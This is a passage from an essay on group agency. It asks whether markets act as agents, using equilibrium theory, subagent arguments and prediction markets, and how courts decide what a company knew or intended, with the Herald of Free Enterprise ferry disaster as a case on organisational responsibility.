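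Under the first three assumptions, and as long as people want more, an equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The assumption that extra amounts add less and less utility then guarantees that the equilibrium maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra dollar. An extra dollar usually adds little to a rich person's utility, so the rich get large weights.

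Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility equal to the logarithm of their apples plus the logarithm of their loaves. There are 40 apples and 40 loaves. Ann owns all the loaves and half the apples, and Ben owns the other 20 apples. By symmetry, one apple trades for one loaf, so Ann's goods are worth three times as much as Ben's. They trade until she has 30 of each and he has 10 of each. A planner maximizing their total utility, with Ann's counted three times and Ben's once, would have divided the food the same way.

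If a court now rules that 20 of the loaves were Ben's all along, trade will leave them with 20 of each, and the planner has to give them equal weight to reproduce that result. The supposed goal has changed only because ownership has, while the apples, loaves and tastes are the same. The planner could learn the right weights only by first working out the equilibrium. An airline's profit target, by contrast, exists before the flights it leads to, and managers can look it up. The weighted sum describes where trade ends up, but nothing in the market stores it or uses it to guide trade.

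### Orderly people, disorderly totals

Total demand does not always behave as if it came from one person with stable tastes. Economists have often built models that assume it does, with a single "representative agent" whose choices stand for a whole country's. Two families are enough to show how this assumption can fail. Each has $24 to spend. One always buys ten loaves of bread and spends the rest on rice, and the other always buys ten bags of rice and spends the rest on bread.

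| | Bread $1, rice $2 | Bread $2, rice $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread family | 10 loaves, 7 bags | 10 loaves, 4 bags |
| Rice family | 4 loaves, 10 bags | 7 loaves, 10 bags |
| Together | 14 loaves, 17 bags | 17 loaves, 14 bags |

Each family's choices are consistent. If the bottom row showed one shopper with $48, her choices would not be. At the first prices, she buys 14 loaves and 17 bags even though 17 loaves and 14 bags would cost only $45, so she must prefer the first basket. At the second prices, the first basket costs $45, but she buys the other. No set of tastes fits both choices. Together, the two families buy more of whichever food is more expensive.

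Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that the rationality of individual consumers implies almost nothing about their total excess demand, which is the amount of each good they want to buy at given prices minus the amount they want to sell. If all consumers are rational in the usual sense, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double, because people's possessions double in value too. And the value of everything people want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell. For any pattern of excess demand with these properties, however odd, there is a group of rational consumers, no more numerous than the goods, who would produce it as long as no price is close to zero. Such an economy may have several equilibria, and price adjustments may lead to none of them.

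The theorem allows any tastes and possessions that produce the odd pattern, and real populations may be more regular. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that anyone who can observe individual incomes, as well as prices and totals, can test whether the data fit a competitive equilibrium. But if we know only the totals, the rationality of the members gives almost no assurance that the whole will look rational. Conversely, the total for Becker's shoppers looks orderly even though they choose at random.

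In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that the representative agent, an imaginary person economists use to judge policies, can mislead even when total demand does fit one person's tastes. He gave a case in which the agent prefers the first of two situations while every person it represents prefers the second.

This is possible because the group never turned down the new total. If everyone prefers his new basket to his old one, the new basket must have cost more than he could spend before, or he would have bought it then. The group therefore couldn't afford the new total either. The economist ranks the two totals by extrapolating from what the group buys at other prices and incomes. Those purchases may fit a single set of tastes and still give the wrong answer about who is better off, because those tastes only summarize total spending.

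### Two people with a veto each

Another argument for treating markets as agents is that they are hard to exploit. If somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, a trader can keep charging her a cent for each swap until her money is gone. Financial markets leave few such opportunities. In *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, rejected the inference that markets must therefore be maximising something.

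His point needs only two people who must both consent to any change. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which they share a pizza and can occasionally swap it. The numbers show how much each person likes three toppings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both like pepperoni slightly better than mushroom, so they will swap mushroom for pepperoni. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David objects. For the same reasons, they won't swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Every swap they accept leaves both of them better off, so a series of swaps can't return them to where they began, and nobody can lead them round a losing cycle.

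Yet no utility function describes what they do. A utility function would give each topping a number, and the pair would trade any topping for one with a higher number. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so those two would need equal numbers. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal numbers too, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

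Everyone in a market can refuse to trade, and rich traders never spontaneously give their wealth to poor ones. Wentworth concluded that a market has a hidden state, the distribution of wealth, that helps determine which trades it will accept. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) illustrates this with two traders, Alice and Bob. Its own figures contain a calculus error, but the point still holds when the error is corrected. Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and one-third in mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. A mushroom costs three peppers. An outsider offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms, twice the going rate.

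If Alice owns nearly everything, say 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, she gains by accepting the trade. If Bob owns nearly everything, say 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, he refuses because he minds losing half his mushrooms more than he values the peppers. The price is the same in both cases, so an outsider could not tell from prices alone whether the market would accept the trade.

Soares replied that competent traders would combine deals that they would reject separately. Suppose the market is offered two deals. One takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the other gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each deal harms one of them, so neither would be accepted alone. If they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than before.

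This persuaded Wentworth that he had been wrong about the pizzas, and the 2023 essay explains why. Suppose the pair is equally likely to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Without an agreement they refuse both swaps, and end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If John promises to allow the first swap and David promises to allow the second, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. If one kind of offer is more common, they can keep the bargain fair by making one of the promises depend on a lottery. After the contract they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one person might. Wentworth and Lorell infer that groups of this kind have a reason to make contracts that turn them into a single agent, and they tease economists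 who deny that markets have a representative agent by asking why nobody has got rich arranging the contracts.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the theory behind this, arguing that no theorem shows that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that leave it worse off than it could have been. Most of the theorems people cite for this claim assume complete preferences, which John and David lack. In a reply posted under *Why Not Subagents?*, he adds that the essay considers only one rule for such a system, vetoing anything that either party ranks below what they have now. A system that also remembers the options it has turned down, and never settles for anything worse than those, can avoid the loss without completing its preferences.

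An actual market is probably not an agent, because its participants cannot all agree to act as one. John and David know each other, agree on the odds and can hold each other to a promise. Wentworth and Lorell concede that people who expect different offers may not agree on terms, and that bargaining can break down. In Hayek's example, months of investigation would not identify the tens of thousands of people who are saving tin, so nobody could get them all to sign a contract. The contracts they do make with each other settle particular exchanges and leave most of their disagreements unresolved.

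### Beliefs without a believer

Markets are better at producing something like a belief. In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens, such as a party winning an election, and nothing if it doesn't. People commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance that the event will happen.

In one simple model, the market then learns much as a rational person would. Two traders have $100 each. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 40%. If both bet to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price settles at the average of their opinions weighted by their money. Here that is 60 cents, which matches neither trader's opinion. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with $133 and the second with $67. If they then trade on a similar event with the same opinions, the price will be 67 cents. A person who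 first gave the two opinions equal credence, and then updated by the rules of probability, would also have gone from 60% to 67%. The distribution of wealth, which made the market's preferences erratic, here reflects who has been right.

Trading also keeps prices consistent with each other. If a ticket for a party's victory and a ticket for its defeat together cost 97 cents, anyone can buy both and make a guaranteed profit of 3 cents. The three judges' majority answers contradicted each other because the court had to answer each question yes or no. Prices of 67 cents for a valid contract, 67 cents for a breach and 33 cents for both are consistent, because a market doesn't have to round two-thirds up to a yes.

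But whether a price can be read as a probability depends on how people bet. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders put a fixed budget on whichever side looks favourable, and their budgets are unrelated to their opinions, then at a price of 60 cents their average estimate of the probability could be anywhere between 36% and 84%.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used an imaginary market to model reasoning about mathematical statements whose truth is not yet known. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows, so it gives no way to decide how confident to be about a distant digit of pi before anyone has computed it. Their algorithm sets prices for tickets that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. The traders are computer programs, and the algorithm adds more of them each day.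 Every day, each program specifies how much it would buy or sell at every possible set of prices, within a budget. The algorithm then finds prices at which all these trades together could make no more than a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the programs must change their orders gradually as prices change.

As a result, no program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many sensible habits follow from this property. If no such program can find a pattern in the far digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents, because otherwise a program could make money by betting against that price. When a fast program can list a series of provable statements, their prices approach $1, often long before the proofs are found. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that trade among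 programs with no opinions can produce well-organised degrees of confidence.

For a functionalist, a belief responds to evidence, fits with other beliefs, and combines with goals to produce action. These prices meet the first two conditions but not the third. Garrabrant's algorithm only publishes numbers. In an ordinary prediction market, the traders act on their own opinions and desire for profit, and their trades set the price.

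An organisation can supply what a market lacks by acting on the market's prices. In the late 1990s Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott set up small markets inside Hewlett-Packard, where employees traded tickets on future sales. In six of the eight cases for which the company had an official forecast, the market's forecast was closer to actual sales. If managers plan production around such a price, it functions as the company's belief rather than the market's.

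### What a market would need

Pettit classes markets as aggregate agency, one effect of many separate actions, and the evidence supports him. A market does pass the test that the obsolete form in the government office failed, since it finds a new way of doing things when the old one stops working. When tin runs short, cans get thinner and beer is sold in bottles. But the cannery is finding a new way to sell food, and the brewer a new way to sell beer. To say that the market has found a new way to reach its own goal, we would have to name a goal that stays the same while the means change. The best candidate, the weighted sum of utilities, changes whenever wealth does.

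To be an agent, a market would need an internal state that sets an aim for the whole, and a way of getting traders to act on that aim even when it conflicts with their own interests. Some markets have a body that supplies both. In much of the United States, the operator of the electricity grid collects offers from power stations, calculates the cheapest combination that will meet demand without overloading the lines, and tells each station how much to generate. If a line fails, it recalculates. This is a much better example than the tin market of a system that changes its means to pursue a goal, but the operator is an organisation with staff, rules and a board, and it uses the power stations' offers as information.

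People who trade with each other could instead do what John and David did, and bind themselves by contract to give up some of their vetoes and follow a common ranking. They would have to agree on how to change the ranking when circumstances changed and on who would enforce it against members who wanted to back out, and in doing so they would have founded something very like a company.

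## How does the law decide what a company knew and intended?

A company can own property, make contracts, sue and face criminal charges in its own name. Many crimes require the offender to have known or intended something, so a court trying a company must decide what the company knew or intended, even though it may consist of thousands of people. The court uses an attribution rule, which determines whose acts, knowledge or intentions count as the company's.

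Suppose a bank must report any customer who withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and commits a crime if it knowingly fails to. One clerk pays a customer $6,000 in the morning, and another pays the same customer $5,000 in the afternoon. Both clerks know the reporting rule, but neither knows about the other's payment. Nobody adds up the two sums, and the bank files no report. Did the bank know that it had paid out $11,000?

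### What kind of person is a company?

Lawyers have traditionally held one of three theories of the company. On the fiction theory, only human beings are persons, and the law treats a company as if it were one. On the aggregate theory, the company's name is shorthand for its members. On the real-entity theory, an organised group has a will of its own, which the law recognises but doesn't create. French and Pettit are close to the third view. Jensen and Meckling's theory of the firm combines the first two.

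An aggregate theorist would look for a member of the bank who knew the total and find none, while a real-entity theorist might look at the bank's own records. But choosing the right theory would not necessarily settle the case. The American philosopher John Dewey showed in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that people had used each theory for opposite purposes.

In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV taught that the Church could not excommunicate a religious corporation, because it had neither a body nor a will, though the Church could still excommunicate its members individually. American companies later used their status as legal fictions to avoid some obligations, and their scattered shareholders were harder to reach than a few priests. As Dewey put it, "it is very convenient to do business as a fiction". But a prosecutor could use the same theory against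 a company, because, as a lawyer quoted by Dewey pointed out, anyone who can imagine a company as a person can also imagine that it has a mind. The real-entity theory was just as flexible. Some people ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them liable for damages, and others did so to protect them from outside control.

Dewey proposed to treat "person" as a technical term in law, just as "dry" has a special meaning when it describes a wine. In his view, a legal person is whatever has legal rights and duties, and lawmakers should decide who or what gets them by looking at the consequences. Legal duties would not change how a tree grows, but a company with a duty to report cash may hire someone to do it.

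A better question for lawyers to ask about the bank is therefore how banks would behave if the law treated them as knowing the total. This still leaves open whose knowledge should count. Courts have mostly dealt with that problem without a general theory. Mark, in *The Personification of the Business Corporation in American Law*, found that after the Second World War lawyers lost interest in the debate about the company's personality, which had once been central to American legal thought.

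### When an employee's crime is the company's

The simplest rule makes a company guilty of the crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. The United States Supreme Court accepted this rule in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909). The railway's assistant traffic manager had paid secret rebates to a sugar company, although federal law required railways to charge everyone the published rates. Under the same law, whatever an employee did within the scope of his job counted as the railway's act. The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The court replied that companies now did most of the country's business, and that Congress could not control rebates effectively if companies were immune from punishment. It called the idea that a company can't commit a crime an "old and exploded doctrine".

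American federal courts now apply the rule widely, including to crimes that require knowledge or intent. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, but the company can be liable even if the employee disobeyed orders. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), managers at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, testified that they had told their purchasing agent to keep out of a boycott of suppliers. He threatened a supplier anyway, and said he did so out of anger at the supplier's representative. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

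Even this strict rule doesn't make the bank guilty. The rule makes an employee's crime the company's crime, and here no employee has committed one. Each clerk's payment counts as the bank's, but neither clerk knowingly failed to report more than $10,000.

### The directing mind

English courts looked for the company's mind at a more senior level. Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum (1915) concerned a cargo lost at sea. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) recounts that the ship ran aground after its engines failed because of poor maintenance. The company that owned the ship could escape liability if the loss had happened without its "actual fault or privity", meaning its own fault or knowledge. Lord Haldane reasoned that a company has no mind of its own, so the court must look for a person who is its "directing mind and will". That person was Lennard, a director who managed the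 ship, and the company couldn't show that he was free from fault.

In Tesco v Nattrass (1972), the House of Lords allowed very few people to count as a company's mind. Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put full-price ones on the shelf, the shop's manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken reasonable care. The judges held that the shop manager was another person. He ran one of several hundred shops, and Tesco's mind consisted of its directors and anyone they had given full control of some part of the business.

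This result favours large companies, because a chain with several layers of management can usually blame someone else for a mistake that a corner shop's owner would have to answer for personally, such as forgetting to check a shelf. The doctrine also helped defeat the manslaughter prosecution of the company that ran the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. In 2018 the High Court held that even the chief executive and finance director of Barclays were not its directing mind for some disputed deals with investors, because the board had kept the final say. The executives who later stood trial over those deals were all acquitted.

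The directors in the example have never heard of the two withdrawals, so under this rule the bank does not know about them. The same would be true even if a clerk had noticed the total and kept quiet.

### Choosing the person by the purpose of the law

The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) changed how English lawyers understood the directing mind. Two of Meridian's investment managers, Koo and Ng, had used its money to buy 49% of a New Zealand company. They were part of a group that wanted to take over the company and use its assets. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they held 5% or more of a listed company to disclose this at once, but Meridian's board didn't know about the purchase.

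The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, held that Meridian had known. The law was meant to let investors find out quickly who was buying a company's shares. If only the board's knowledge counted, a fund could keep a purchase secret for as long as its directors paid no attention. The court therefore counted the knowledge of the people with authority to buy the shares.

In his *Meridian* judgment, Lord Hoffmann explained Haldane's phrase as an answer to what one shipping statute required. His conclusion was close to Dewey's: there is "in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules that fix whose acts count as the company's. These rules may differ from one law to another. If an employee who has permission to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly, it doesn't follow that the company is guilty of manslaughter.

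Whether a person's knowledge or intent counts as the company's can also depend on who is suing. In Singularis v Daiwa (2019), a company's sole shareholder had fraudulently taken about $204 million from its account at Daiwa, an investment bank. When the company's liquidators sued Daiwa for making the payments, Daiwa argued that the fraud was the company's own. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because Daiwa's duty of care was meant to protect its client from this kind of theft. His dishonesty might well have counted as the company's if someone he had cheated on its behalf had sued it.

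Under Lord Hoffmann's reasoning, a court could treat the clerks' knowledge as the bank's, because reporting depends on the people who hand out the cash. If one clerk had known the total, the bank would count as knowing it too. But each clerk knew about only one payment, so the court would have to combine what the two clerks knew to convict the bank.

### Adding up what employees know

In the United States, the First Circuit approved something close to this in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough presented between two and four cheques at the bank, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on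 31 counts.

The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court agreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape a duty because the employees who handle one part of a task don't know about another.

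Under this rule, the bank in the example knew about the $6,000 and the $5,000, so one could argue that it knew about the $11,000. The real case was easier because McDonough got his money from one teller in one payment. The teller could see the total, even if somebody else had to supply the knowledge that the law required a report. In the example, both clerks knew what the law required, but the two payments were never added together anywhere in the bank, so the total could not have led anyone to fill in a form. A functionalist would therefore have little reason to say that the bank believed it had paid out $11,000.

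In the 1980s, American courts heard cases closer to the example. In one, Anzalone bought three cheques, each for less than $10,000, from three tellers at two branches of a bank on the same day, and nine more on later days. The First Circuit held that the bank committed no crime, because it didn't know that Anzalone was splitting up the transactions to avoid a report, as the court later recalled in McDonough's case. One judge thought that the bank should have reported the first day's purchases. A Department of Justice brief describes another case, in which a man made cash transactions worth $12,750 at three branches of a savings bank on 29 October 1985, without telling the staff how they were connected. The court convicted him of causing the bank not to file a report and sentenced him to a year in prison.

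The Treasury later made banks treat a customer's cash transactions on one day as a single transaction, provided the bank knows that they are all that customer's and total more than $10,000. The rule leaves the meaning of "knows" open. The equivalent rule for casinos is more precise, because it says that a casino knows the total if any employee does, including one who learned it from the casino's records. A total that no employee has noticed doesn't count, even if it could be worked out from those records.

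The conviction of the Bank of New England had a second basis, which LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* summarises as "flagrant organizational indifference". The crime was a wilful failure to report, and information alone doesn't make a failure wilful. Two facts known to different people can together imply a third, but it is harder to see how two clerks' innocent intentions could combine into a decision to break the law. The English judge Patrick Devlin made this objection in 1951, when he refused to combine two innocent states of mind into a dishonest one.

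Later American courts have limited pooling for similar reasons. In United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest while advising the government's nuclear regulator. The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew to decide whether the company had knowingly made false claims. A federal appeal court rejected this approach because it could turn scattered, innocent pieces of knowledge into fraud. After decisions like this, a prosecutor might use the two clerks' knowledge to show what information the bank had, but would need other evidence that the bank had wilfully kept it from the authorities.

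### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" covers attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the part where the offence took place.

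In the bank's case, a prosecutor would look at how the bank trained its clerks and how managers had reacted to earlier missed reports. If branch managers had been telling new staff not to worry about split withdrawals, the bank could be guilty even though neither clerk was. If the bank took reporting seriously and this was an isolated failure, a conviction would be unlikely. For crimes of negligence, the Code also allows courts to combine several employees' conduct, so it would be easier to show that the bank had been careless than that it knew the total. The Australian Law Reform Commission reported in 2020 that courts had rarely needed to apply the culture provisions.

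The Australian law professor Elise Bant has proposed a more direct approach, called systems intentionality. She infers a company's intentions from its systems, meaning its settled ways of doing things. On this view, if a shop's tills add an unwanted bag to every bill for a year, the company intends to charge for the bags, whoever programmed the tills. This resembles French's appeal to company policy, but Bant starts from what the company does rather than from its organisation chart.

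The High Court of Australia gave her model its most prominent support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran an online college, and the government paid it students' tuition fees, which the students then owed as loans. To guard against recruiters who signed up unsuitable people, the college used to telephone applicants before enrolling them and withdraw students who showed no sign of studying before they became liable for the fees. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards. Neilson (2024), in *High Court decision a 'game changer' for corporate fraudsters*, reports that it did so to get more government money. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the college claimed and kept about $54 million for students who were unsuitable or didn't know they had enrolled.

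The High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, cited Bant's model in separate opinions (University of Western Australia, 2024). Bant told Neilson that companies could now face penalties for "knowing and deliberate" strategies to prey on people. But the case concerned a civil consumer law, and Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* interprets the ruling as making intention irrelevant if a company sets up a system that creates a foreseeable risk and the risk comes about. The ruling therefore gives Bant's model weighty support but doesn't establish it as a test for criminal intent.

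Her approach, applied to the bank, shifts attention from the clerks to the software. Suppose the software used to add up each customer's withdrawals every evening, and managers switched this off because the reports annoyed good customers. The bank then looks much like the college, and its system is good evidence that it meant to let reports lapse. If the software never had this function and nobody had thought of adding it, the same two payments suggest carelessness at most.

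The model is less convincing when a harmful pattern develops without anyone choosing it, as NASA's tolerance of damaged seals did. A regular result may come from neglect, so it is better evidence of intention if the organisation kept the system after learning that it produced that result.

### The senior manager in Britain

The British Parliament has kept the approach of looking for a guilty individual but has widened the range of people whose guilt can make a company guilty. As Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) explains, a directing mind was easier to find in a small company than in a large one. From 26 December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made an organisation guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

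The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, extended this rule to all crimes and repealed the earlier version. Section 250, in force since 29 June, defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. An organisation is not guilty under the section if everything took place outside the United Kingdom and it would not have committed an offence by doing the same things itself.

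Travers Smith, citing the government's explanatory notes, points out that the company need not have authorised the crime. A finance director who falsifies the accounts can make the company guilty even if nobody gave her permission. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns that the company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. It is still arguable which middle managers the definition covers. One supermarket among hundreds is hardly a substantial part of the business, but a region with eighty of them might be.

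A separate offence in the 2023 Act, failure to prevent fraud, doesn't require a guilty senior manager. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of this offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Kingsley Napley (2025) describes the offence as strict liability, because prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in charge knew about the fraud. Unlike section 250, it allows a defence if the organisation had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

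The bank in the example would not be guilty under either law, because no senior manager committed a crime and no clerk committed fraud. The differences between the rules are clearer when somebody at the bank is at fault. In one variation, the second clerk sees from the account that the total is $11,000 and ignores it to save the bank trouble. In another, the manager in charge of all the branches orders staff not to add up withdrawals, so that the bank can avoid filing reports. The table gives the likely results if the same reporting crime existed everywhere.

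| Rule | Clerk ignores the total | Manager forbids adding up |
|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | guilty | guilty |
| Directing mind | not guilty | guilty only if the board gave her full control |
| Purpose of the law | guilty | guilty |
| Pooled knowledge | guilty | guilty, with her order as evidence of wilfulness |
| Australian culture provisions | guilty only if the bank tolerated such conduct | guilty |
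| Bant's systems | not guilty, because one lapse is not a system | guilty |
| UK senior-manager rule | not guilty | guilty |

In the first variation, the bank is guilty under employer liability even if it trained the clerk well and warned her about exactly this, but under the senior-manager rule it is not guilty even if it trained her badly, as long as nobody senior took part in the crime.

### Whose speech, and whose belief?

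Courts also have to attribute speech and beliefs to companies when companies claim rights. In Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819), the United States Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking control of a private college by rewriting its charter. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" that exists only in law, but he didn't have to attribute any opinions to the college, because he held that the charter was a contract the state couldn't break. Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010) concerned a non-profit company's film attacking Hillary Clinton. The court struck down limits on what companies could spend on their own election messages and treated their speech as that of associations of citizens, although the shareholders of a large business may disagree with what its managers pay to publish. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores (2014), the court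 let a chain of craft shops leave some contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance because the family that owned the chain objected on religious grounds. It treated the owners' belief as the company's, without counting the beliefs of the thousands of employees. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* notes that critics often blame such decisions on the idea that a company is a person. But in both recent cases the judges based the company's rights on those of the people behind it, which is closer to the aggregate theory. In the Hobby Lobby case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the owners had set up a separate legal person, which shielded them from its debts, and asked why the separation should hold only when it suited them.

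## Who is responsible when an organisation does harm?

A court that convicts a company has applied an attribution rule. It hasn't established whether the company itself deserves blame, or whether blaming the company reduces the blame that the people who work there deserve. Both questions arise in the loss of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, a case that philosophers of group agency often discuss.

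The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with about 460 passengers and a crew of 80. Its bow doors, through which cars drove aboard, were open. As it gathered speed, the sea poured onto the car deck, and the ferry capsized within minutes just outside the harbour. A government summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the deaths at 193, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed when it reported that September.

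The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had to make sure that someone closed them, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure, and he left the car deck when he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The bosun was still on that deck, but he had never considered closing the doors part of his job. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and relied on a standing order for captains to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem.

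Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, but he thought the underlying faults lay higher up, and wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. The company's ships had gone to sea with their doors open at least five times before, and managers who knew about this hadn't warned the other captains. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. One manager replied by asking whether they also needed an indicator to show that the man in charge of the doors was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

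In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being can commit that crime. The judge rejected this argument, but the trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the prosecution dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun after the judge found too little evidence against the company and the other five individuals, including the captain. The prosecution hadn't proved the guilt of anyone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind.

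Prosecutors tried to avoid the directing-mind rule after a high-speed train hit a freight train at Southall, in west London, in 1997, killing seven people and injuring 151. The high-speed train had two devices to stop it passing a red signal, but both were switched off and only one man was in the cab. The train company admitted a safety offence and was fined £1.5 million for what the trial judge called a serious fault of senior management. The manslaughter charges failed, and the Court of Appeal explained why in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000). A jury can convict a defendant of grossly negligent manslaughter without evidence of what the defendant was thinking, but it can convict a company only if an identified person was grossly negligent and the law treats that person's conduct as the company's. The court rejected the prosecution's suggestion that several managers' minor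 failures could be added together to make a gross one, and left any change to Parliament.

### What a responsibility gap is

On a strict definition, a responsibility gap exists if three things are true:

1. An agent that can't bear responsibility does a certain thing.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. If a human being had done the same thing, that person would be responsible.

The first clause excludes floods and landslides. It also excludes an example from *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), in which pedestrians converge on a town centre in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the crush injures some of them. Neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, and the crowd is too disorganised to be an agent, so no responsibility is missing.

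The Herald case fits the third clause well. If a man who owned a single ferry had known that it had sailed five times with its doors open, and had joked about the request for a warning light, he would plainly be to blame for the deaths. The second clause fits less well, because several people were partly to blame. List therefore uses a looser definition, under which a gap exists whenever the individuals' combined responsibility falls short of what seems right for the harm.

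List points out that when blaming individuals doesn't account for all the harm, it doesn't follow that the company is responsible for the rest. Unfortunately, there may sometimes be no one to blame for it. Or we may have judged the individuals too leniently. A manager who rejected the warning light had no control over whether the Herald's doors were open on 6 March, but he did have control over how likely it was that one of the company's ships would sooner or later sail with its doors open. We can blame him for running that risk. This accounts for part of the remaining blame, but it may not account for all of it if dozens of people over several years each raised the risk slightly.

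### Could the ferry company have been fit to blame?

Anyone who argues that a company is responsible in its own right must explain what makes anything "fit to be held responsible", in Pettit's phrase. List gives three conditions, which he treats as each necessary and together sufficient. The agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on those judgments. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to make them. And it must have the freedom and control needed to make a choice. Many animals pursue goals but fail the first condition, so we don't blame them.

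A ferry company could meet the first condition by giving a safety committee the job of deciding which practices are acceptable, and the power to keep a ship in port. It could meet the second by sending every report of an open-door sailing to one office, where somebody would notice that it had happened five times. Control is harder to establish. List requires at least that the company could have done something else, and that its own aims and beliefs made the difference to what it did, rather than an accident like a person's muscle spasm. The company fitted the lights very quickly after the disaster, which is fairly good evidence that it could have fitted them before.

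However, the company's procedures for judging right and wrong were so poor that it may have failed the first condition. In that case, nobody could blame the worst-run companies. List proposes to prevent this through licensing. Before operating in a high-stakes business, a powerful organisation would have to show that it has the procedures that make it fit to be held responsible, much as universities have to satisfy an accrediting body. By that standard, nobody should have let this company run ferries. One could also say that the company had the ability to judge right and wrong but failed to use it, since its board could have discussed safety at any meeting. On this view, the company has no more excuse than a person who never stops to think.

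### What the members answer for

Even if the company is to blame, its members may be too. List distinguishes three kinds of role through which members can share responsibility if they act knowingly and voluntarily. People in enacting roles carry out what the group does, as the officers and crew did on the Herald. People in authorising roles, such as directors, owners and even regulators, approve it or let it happen, and they include the managers who refused the lights. People in design roles set up the organisation, and they include whoever wrote the order that allowed a captain to assume all was well if no one reported a problem.

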